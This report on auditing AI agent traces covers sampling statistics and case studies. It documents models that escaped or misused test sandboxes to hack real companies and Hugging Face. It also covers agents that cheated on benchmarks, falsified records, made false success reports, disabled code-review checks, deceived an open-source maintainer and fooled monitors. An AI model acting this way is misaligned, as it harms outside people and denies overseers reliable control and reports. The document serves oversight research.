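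Language models can read far more traces than people can, but checking large numbers of them is expensive. AISI paid about £30 to run one check on 90 long traces. At that rate, one check of 141,006 traces would cost around £47,000, and each further question would cost the same. The estimate is rough, since prices have changed and shorter traces cost less, but it helps explain why auditors still sample.

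A targeted search can do much better than a random one. Suppose a quick filter narrows the 141,006 runs down to 2,000, and three of the six bad runs are among them. If the reviewer reads a random 1,000 of these, the chance of finding at least one bad run is about 88%, compared with 4% for the same amount of reading before. But the filter has to select for something that bad runs have in common, and when nobody knows what the failure looks like, it may throw out all six.

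Targeting also distorts any estimate of how common a failure is, because the reviewer has read mostly suspicious runs. To address this, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, sampled both flagged and unflagged traces. They built language model scanners for four kinds of flaw in agent tests, such as answers accidentally available to the agent. For each test, they aimed to have people grade 25 traces that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, and weighted each graded trace by the number of traces it represented.

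The shop could use the same method. If a scanner flags 50 of 10,000 conversations, an employee can read all 50 and a random 200 of the other 9,950. Each of the 200 represents about 50 unflagged conversations. If one of them contains an invented damage report, the shop would estimate that the scanner missed about 50 such reports, although an estimate from a single case is very uncertain. Without the 200, the shop could not estimate how many cases the scanner missed. Dubois and colleagues also advise reviewers to sample runs that a scanner did not flag.

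### Estimating what remains unseen

The calculations so far assume that the number of bad runs is known, but an auditor never knows it. Statisticians can use the discoveries already made to estimate how much is still undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest records many common species and a few rare ones, and wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. *STADS* treats test inputs as insects and program behaviours as species.

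Rare discoveries carry most of the information about what remains to be found. If an ecologist has caught many species exactly once, there are probably more that she has not caught at all. The Good-Turing estimate quantifies this by dividing the number of species seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of samples, n.

An auditor can estimate how often new failure types will appear by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of runs reviewed. Suppose a team has reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen runs and seen four failure types exactly once. The estimate is 4/2,000 = 0.002, so the team should expect one new type in about 500 runs. If a trace takes ten minutes to read, finding the next type will take about 83 hours. The estimate helps the team decide whether to continue, but it doesn't measure how harmful the next failure type will be.

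A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types are still unseen. In large samples, the estimate is approximately f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If the team has seen four types once and two types twice, the estimate is 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen types.

Böhme illustrated these methods with a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. A program called AFL generated random inputs and recorded which path each one took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. Guesses based on the time since the last discovery were far less steady and could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

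The estimate of the total was less accurate. After a day, the Chao1 estimate was that AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of roughly 5,200. But AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. An audit team that stopped at an estimated 98% could likewise underestimate how much it had left to find.

The test produced no crash all week, but Böhme could still put an upper limit on the risk of one because he had counted ordinary paths as well as crashes. A crash would have been something new, so the chance of a crash on the next input could be no larger than the chance of anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point, that the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the risk when testing has exposed no error.

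To use this argument, the shop would have to sort every conversation by type, including the harmless ones. If 30 types had occurred exactly once in 2,000 runs, the estimated chance of a new type in the next run would be 1.5%, and the chance of a new type of failure should be no higher. This bound is loose, but the shop can calculate it without having found any failures.

Agents are much less suited to the method than image libraries. AFL's instrumentation automatically assigns each input to a path, and a second tool reports memory errors. With agents, a person or a language model has to decide whether two runs show the same type of behaviour, and the estimate depends on that decision. If the team in the earlier example merged two of its four rare types into one, it would have only two types seen exactly once, and its estimate would fall by half. If it mistook a failure for normal behaviour,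 it would not count that failure as a new type. Böhme also notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate, and an audit's estimates likewise apply only to runs like those in the sample.

### When a review finds nothing

A team reviews 3,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no bad ones. If 1 in 1,000 runs were bad, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million runs would include 1,000 bad ones. If each were an invented damage report with a $100 refund, the shop would lose $100,000 despite the clean review.

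A good approximation for the highest rate that a clean review leaves open is

p ≈ 3 / (n × s),

where n is the number of runs reviewed and s is the share of bad runs that the reviewer would recognise, or one minus the miss rate. The table uses it to show how many bad runs per million could remain after a clean review, at 95% confidence.

| Runs reviewed, none bad | Reviewer misses none | Misses one in five | Misses half |
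|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 125 | 200 |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as much reading, so very rare failures soon become impractical to rule out. Even a perfect reviewer would have to read about three million runs to show that fewer than one in a million is bad.

For common problems, a clean review is quite informative. Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a flaw in 5% or more of a test's traces would take about 75 clean traces if people graded them and recognised 80% of the flaws. It would take about 120 with a scanner that recognised half of the flaws. A shop that wanted to know whether its agent routinely invented damage reports could get an answer in a few days.

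Böhme quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". Böhme replies that testing can at least show their absence with a certain probability. This is true for random samples from a well-defined set of inputs, but several of the conditions that such a probability depends on are hard to meet in an agent audit.

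### What breaks the bound

The miss rate is the hardest number to obtain. Mohl and colleagues assumed that scanners miss 50% of flaws and called this conservative, but in their own tests five of the eight combinations of scanner model and flaw did worse. The best scanner recognised 93% of the flaws it was looking for and the worst 17%. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, a clean review would need about 350 traces if the scanner recognised 17% of flaws, compared with 120 at 50%. The 17% figure is very uncertain because the team had few confirmed cases. The people who provided the reference answers may also have overlooked flaws.

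Measuring the miss rate requires many known failures. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases, which would mean reading around 1,000 traces if one in ten had the flaw. If only 6 in 141,006 runs had it, a team would have to review about 2.35 million runs to find 100 cases. The team could plant artificial failures instead, but only of kinds it had already thought of, so it could not measure the miss rate for failures nobody has imagined.

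A second clean pass by the same tool doesn't prove that the traces are harmless either. Stein and colleagues gave Meerkat a difficult collection of about 600 traces, in which six together formed a cyberattack, and ran it ten times at each of four levels of effort. Only one of the ten runs at the lowest level ranked the harmful traces better than chance, compared with five at the highest level, which used about 13 times as much reasoning. An auditor who ran it once at the highest level would have had a 50% chance of missing the attack.

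In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. "To the best of our knowledge", it adds, no model has cheated in those results without AISI noticing. AISI could have made the same statement in good faith if a model had cheated and fooled its reviewers. It treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds. It says it can often detect cheating by combining manual review with such tools, but that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

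The bound applies only to the runs the team sampled from, so a review becomes less relevant when the model changes. If the shop reviews 3,000 conversations in May and updates its agent in June, it has no statistical basis for applying the result to July's conversations. CAISI recommends transcript review for new models as well as new tests, because a new model might find new ways to cheat. Changes in the agent's tools, instructions or customers can matter just as much. For example, the person with many accounts may start the day after the review ends.

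Dependence between runs can weaken the bound even when nothing has changed. In AISI's 2025 study, each model attempted 71 tasks ten times each, making 710 attempts. Suppose a reviewer had found nothing wrong in one model's 710 traces. If the attempts were independent, the reviewer could put the rate of bad runs on tasks of this kind below about 0.4%. But if a task that provokes bad behaviour does so on every attempt, ten attempts provide no more information than one, and the bound rises to about 4%. Mohl and colleagues' calculations also assume independent traces. Drawing traces at random from a complete archive avoids the problem for claims about that archive, but not for predictions about future tasks.

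All these calculations also assume that the archive is complete and accurate. Some runs may be missing because logging failed or someone removed them. Dubois and colleagues mention filtering out incomplete runs as a normal part of preparing data. That makes sense for many studies of test results, but an auditor who did it could discard the runs in which an agent crashed a system or lost its connection after doing damage. Other harm leaves no sign in the trace, and Mohl and colleagues point out that a scanner cannot identify a problem that is not observable there.

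Records can also be false. Investigators in one case found that some agent records had been changed. If an altered trace looks harmless, reading more traces or reading them more carefully does not help. The shop would have to compare its traces with records that the agent could not change, such as the payment service's own list of refunds.

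## Finding that a sandbox did not hold

The figure of 6 bad runs in 141,006 comes from a review Anthropic carried out in July 2026. The company had tested its Claude models in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet connection. The traces showed that some of the sandboxes were online, and that Claude had used the connection to break into real companies.

### Anthropic's review

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI models, had built the exercises around fictional companies.

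On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records two days later for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a sealed environment. It found suspicious traces the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. A random sample of 1,000 traces would probably have missed them.

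A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, although the earliest incidents dated from April. On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. It got credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about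 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had carried on after reaching the same conclusion in all four of its runs.

This review was closer to detection than to discovery, because Anthropic already knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure. The April traces had been in storage for three months, and Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed traces and network logs more thoroughly. The case is strong evidence that reviewers can use traces to identify a failed sandbox and its victims, but much weaker evidence that they will look in time without a prompt from outside.

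### What the first review missed

In August, before METR's investigation began, Anthropic was assembling traces to share with METR when it found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. That search had relied on AI agents because there were so many traces and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. One of the missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic reported this in September, bringing the total to seven runs in four incidents, not counting an incident that UK AISI reported from its own tests.

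Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million traces, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a weak test of the method, since a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The search also gives little evidence about sandboxes that failed in ways unrelated to the internet.

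The September assessment changed the explanation for the incidents as well as the count. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

To test those statements, the researchers restarted each model from a chosen point in its trace, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and recorded whether it acted differently. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. When the researchers restarted it from the same point, it stopped in only about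 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both behaviours before and does not consider them new kinds of failure.

Stated reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer in the same way. In a test on the Mythos 5 trace, one of Anthropic's systems for reviewing finished runs flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning made them look like part of a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because the same system caught the research model's incident, and Anthropic thinks the system would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written down the harm it was causing. Reviewing each trace both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

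METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave METR access to employees and to traces from outside the period of the incidents. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR's November 5 report covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation. The public account of the four incidents therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

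### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that was open by mistake. The victim, Hugging Face, seems to have noticed before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

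Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a second limit that failed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in the attack.

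Hugging Face's own records could show a break-in, but probably not the reason for it. The investigators found a probable motive in the agents' messages and stated reasoning. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the automated scorer to reject any answer obtained improperly. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

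Given this motive, removing the impossible tasks might have done a great deal to prevent the behaviour. Protecting the answers better would have done little to discourage agents that already had them.

The agents' statements about their motives could be misleading, as Claude's were, but some of their behaviour supports the same conclusion. Activity on the message board fell after the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. However, many runs ended at about the same time, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified, which could also explain the fall. Redwood Research reports in its version of the report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

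The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They returned once to run further experiments and ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again because they had reported that the data were incomplete. They worked with about 1,300 traces and used roughly $400,000 of API credits for OpenAI's models, some of them on experiments. OpenAI provided the credits free. Each trace was extremely long, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

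The records were also missing a small share of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the traces the investigators evaluated, though always on a small scale.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own handling of the incident, so the investigation does not explain why the company took until July 20 to connect the attack with its agents.

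### The same fault at other companies

Irregular's misconfiguration also affected tests for other AI companies. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed a second incident, in which a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that this was separate from the Hugging Face attack. The next day, Meta announced that one of its models had broken into an outside service. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, report that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised to publish a full retrospective.

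Google's case took much longer to become public. Its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies in May, using publicly available credentials or guessed passwords. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the incidents in late July, but Google confirmed its own only on September 18, after a report in The Wall Street Journal (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google says that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

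According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google made sure the three companies knew, but considered public disclosure unnecessary because the model had not damaged them. This overlooks the value of disclosure to other operators, such as Anthropic, which started its own review only because OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack.

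Anthropic's findings may have helped expose the incidents at Google and Meta. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular warned the other companies at about that time. The connection is uncertain because the Irish Times instead links Irregular's warning to Google with the Hugging Face attack.

### A gap in SaltBench

An audit can also establish that a faulty sandbox did no harm. Hickey (2026), in *SaltBench*, describes such a fault in a benchmark for coding agents. The sandbox was supposed to stop agents from reading credentials and other protected files, and the experiment could start only after the sandbox had passed a series of tests. These tests tried to read the files through the command shell, which ran inside the sandbox. But the agent's own file-reading tool ran outside it, so the sandbox did not restrict that tool.

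Hickey found the gap only after the experiments. A new test could no longer establish what the agents had done, but the traces could. In one group of 278 runs, no agent had tried to use the file tool on a protected location. A faulty search of the traces could also have found no attempts, so Hickey checked that the search correctly classified successful reads, refused reads and reads of unprotected files. In a separate experiment, one agent did try to open a file in a protected location with the tool. Nothing blocked the attempt, but the agent obtained nothing because the file did not exist.

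This clean result is more convincing than most because Hickey searched every trace in the group for one precisely defined action. Agents could still have misbehaved in ways the search did not cover.

| Case | Intended limit | Who noticed first | Delay | What the audit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first three incidents | No internet access | Anthropic, reviewing old traces | About three months for the earliest | Three victims and the harm to each |
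| Claude, fourth incident | No internet access | Anthropic, assembling traces for METR | About seven months | A case that the first search had missed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No internet access, and no contact between agents | Apparently Hugging Face | Five days to its disclosure, nine until OpenAI made the connection | The number of agents, a probable motive and evidence of falsified records |
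| Gemini | No internet access | Irregular | Two to three months | Three affected companies |
| Meta's model | No internet access | Irregular | Unknown | One affected service |
| SaltBench | No access to protected files | Hickey, checking the sandbox | Until after the experiments | Evidence that agents in 278 runs had not used the gap |

### Testing the sandbox beforehand

All of the incidents at Irregular had a simple cause, and someone might have prevented them by trying to open a public website from one of the test machines before any model used it. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every path to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such a test takes far less work than reviewing 141,006 runs, and it prevents harm that a review can only detect afterwards. An operator who has time for only one should test the sandbox.

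But the people running the test have to agree on the correct result. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular says the access was unintentional. An engineer who assumed the machines were meant to be online would not have seen a successful connection as a fault.

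A test also covers only the routes that someone thinks to try. Hickey's tests of the sandbox passed because they all used the shell. OpenAI's models left their environment through a previously unknown flaw, so an ordinary connection test would probably not have detected it.

Runtime monitors could have stopped some of the attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor, which blocks dangerous actions, on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three runs almost immediately, but they would also have blocked the exercises themselves. New monitors for detecting sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic built them after the incidents.

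A connection test can show that a sandbox is faulty, but not who was harmed while it was in use. Anthropic needed the traces to identify which organisations to warn. The online shop could replace its faulty test credentials at once, but it would need the payment records to find out which refunds had paid out real money.

If the sandbox had been properly sealed, Anthropic would also not have learned how its models behaved when a task was impossible and a real system was within reach. Its testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. After the incidents, Anthropic built one on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use,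 because the automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was simulated. Still, the behaviour was easy to reproduce once Anthropic knew from the traces what to test for.

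## Harmful actions that stayed within an agent's permissions

Each refund at the online shop was within the agent's permissions and did not depend on a faulty limit, but the damage reported as the reason for it was invented. Reviewers have found many real cases in which the limits allowed every tool call, yet the agent cheated, invented results or went beyond what its user wanted.

In some of these cases, the agent broke a written instruction but stayed within its permissions because no software enforced the instruction. Published collections often count such cases together with attempts to get around a working safeguard, so their totals include more than harm within permissions.

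### What a permission check leaves out

A coding agent might be allowed to download files from GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that it can install software libraries. A download would then pass the permission check whether the file is a library or the published answer to the problem the agent is supposed to solve, and the command may be identical in both cases.

A permitted action can still be wrong if the agent has a bad intent, reports something false, goes beyond what the user asked for or harms other people.

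| What was wrong | Allowed action | Why it was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Downloading a newer version of a library | The agent copied the answer to its task from it |
| Truth | Writing a summary for the user | The summary reported tests that the agent never ran |
| Scope | Adding code to a project's main version | The user had not agreed to skip the required review |
| Effect | Posting on a public website | The message pressed a stranger to accept malicious code |

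Each of these judgements needs different evidence. To judge intent, a reviewer needs the steps before and after the action. To find false statements, the reviewer compares what the agent said with the results the tools returned. Scope depends on what the user asked for, and effects often appear only in records from outside the run. A check on a single call usually has access to none of this evidence.

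### Allowed tools used to cheat

When CAISI searched its stored test runs for cheating, it found agents misusing a command shell and an internet connection that it had deliberately given them for the tests. One test, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. OpenAI's GPT-5 found an answer or a walkthrough online in three runs, and OpenAI's older model o3 did so in one.

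In another test, SWE-bench Verified, agents have to fix real bugs in open-source software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. A third OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special logic for the tests. In one, a bug was making a built-in check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

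On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o was meant to send a specially written request to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scorer tested only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success.

Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench succeeded by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded by looking up newer code and 0.2% by defeating the tests. The CVE-Bench figure depends heavily on the test itself, because CAISI's version has only 15 tasks and several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of them. Removing those loopholes would lower the rate without any change in the models. However, closing every loophole in advance is difficult because, as Hamin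 and Edelman note, permission to run code opens up many unintended ways to solve a task.

Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one challenge, and some guessed in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests that would grade them. The scorer restores the original tests before grading, so the edits didn't affect the scores and couldn't be detected from them. CAISI found the edits only by searching the traces.

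UK AISI's 2026 study of cheating counted attempts as well as successes. AISI gave five models hacking tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules, and used a language model to review each run for actions that left the scope or broke a rule. It revised this reviewer several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rates for the other models were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

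More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. AISI's rates include attempts to defeat real limits, such as attacks on the machine the agent was running on. They are not comparable with CAISI's rates, which cover only successful cheating in older runs. Another common method, searching the web for a solution, required only an open internet connection.

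An agent's intent is harder to establish than its actions. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating in their stated reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which determines how much it writes at each step, wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, its reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

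Experiments can provide better evidence of intent than a model's stated reasoning. *Why do models task game* examines "task gaming", in which a model appears to complete a task without doing so. It reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed a task. A fixed bad habit or an honest misunderstanding of the task would not easily explain that. But an operator can often act without knowing the agent's intent. The shop, for example, has to stop refunds based on invented damage, whatever led the agent to invent it.

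### False reports of success

Asking an agent about misconduct may not reveal it. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged the action, it often said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

False reports are also common in ordinary work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from Transluce, a research organisation, and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. The language model Claude Opus 5 compared what each agent told its user with the results in the trace. It flagged claims that the evidence contradicted and claims to have verified something the agent had not verified,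 but in both cases only if an accurate report would have been easy to give.

The reviewer model found at least one such claim in 34.7% of 4,788 public sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. It classed 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's as severe, meaning the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. Transluce's researchers had checked samples by hand while writing the reviewer's instructions, and a second model argued against every severe finding. The rates still depend on the threshold the researchers chose.

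Two of Transluce's examples show how wide the category is. In the milder one, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it could not open the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link into the code and the update had gone through, so the claim was probably true, and the user could easily check it.

In one severe example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers for other agents to follow. It asked sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned an empty reply each time. The agent made up an answer to each question, wrote the answers into the project's files as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. The user was baffled, because nobody had asked them anything. The agent had permission to write to those files, and no file-access rule could have checked whether the user had made those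 decisions.

### More than the user asked for

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check on their work without the user's permission. In one case, a project required an approving review and passing automatic tests before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent's code had passed the tests, but nobody had reviewed it. The agent told the user "Merging now", removed both requirements, added its code and restored the requirements. The new code went live automatically. The project enforced the review requirement, but the agent had permission to switch it off.

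The reviewer model found such conduct in 14.7% of 4,990 public sessions and classed it as severe in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions the rate was 0.7%, with no severe cases. Agents often described skipping a check as pragmatic, especially when they considered the change small. One developer's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe public cases, possibly because they contained explicit rules for reviewing code. Many other sessions had no such rules, so the overall rate partly depends on how many users had set up a check.

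By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had listed 44 of the more striking cases, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight was needed to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Overreach can include breaking out of a sandbox, so some of these agents went beyond their permissions.

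The agents usually seem to have been trying to finish the task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to complete the work or appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records. METR therefore judged that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents if someone had applied it. That conclusion was reasonable for those incidents, but later events have weakened it as a general claim. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents falsified some of their own records, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that they did so to hide how they had completed tasks. On October 6, METR warned that AI systems were starting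 to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

Monitoring can also fail against a determined opponent. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have detected the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks current models would find such an attack very hard, because they have to reason in writing about difficult tasks. This protection would weaken if models could plan without leaving a readable record.

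### An open internet connection

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI's own tests of AI agents affected people who were not involved in them. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs in total. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, but in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

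In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing. It then submitted a new version of the harmful code, claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

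AISI's limits allowed the agents to open an account, post a comment and send a file, which are all ordinary uses of an internet connection. But these actions broke GitHub's terms of service. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

The first warning came on the morning of July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. They had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had started on July 25.

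The alert had come from one test machine, and AISI needed the traces to find out what else had happened. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading. They found that agents had sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where other people's AI tools might follow them. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

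Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 10 runs containing these actions were therefore Mythos 5 runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used that model. This fraction is a poor estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what others had left, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, since agents sometimes acted in the same way when their instructions were correct.

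It is also unclear whether the agents believed their surroundings were real. In some passages of the traces, an agent considers this question, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. Deceiving a real maintainer is harmful either way, but it would be more worrying if the agent knew the maintainer was real than if it thought it was playing a game.

Tighter permissions would probably have stopped much of this. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test. But it had not expected agents to use a connection meant for downloading tools against real people, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

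### Loud and silent failures

People can notice some failures without an audit. If an agent deletes a company's production database, the company's service stops working and staff know within minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* page lists a smaller example, in which OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made an unauthorised $31.43 purchase, a charge that a cardholder can find on a statement. Traces can still help to explain such failures.

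A silent failure produces results that look normal or better than normal. When o3 copied a bug fix, its test score went up. Anthropic describes a constructed scenario in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment and secretly replaced some of the numbers it needed with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. A researcher who trusted the output would have drawn a conclusion from an experiment that had not been run as intended.

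A failure is likely to go unreported when the person it harms cannot notice it. The refund agent's invented damage reports go undetected because the customers who receive the money have no reason to complain, and the refunds look valid in the shop's accounts. If the agent invented reasons to refuse refunds instead, angry customers would soon contact the shop.

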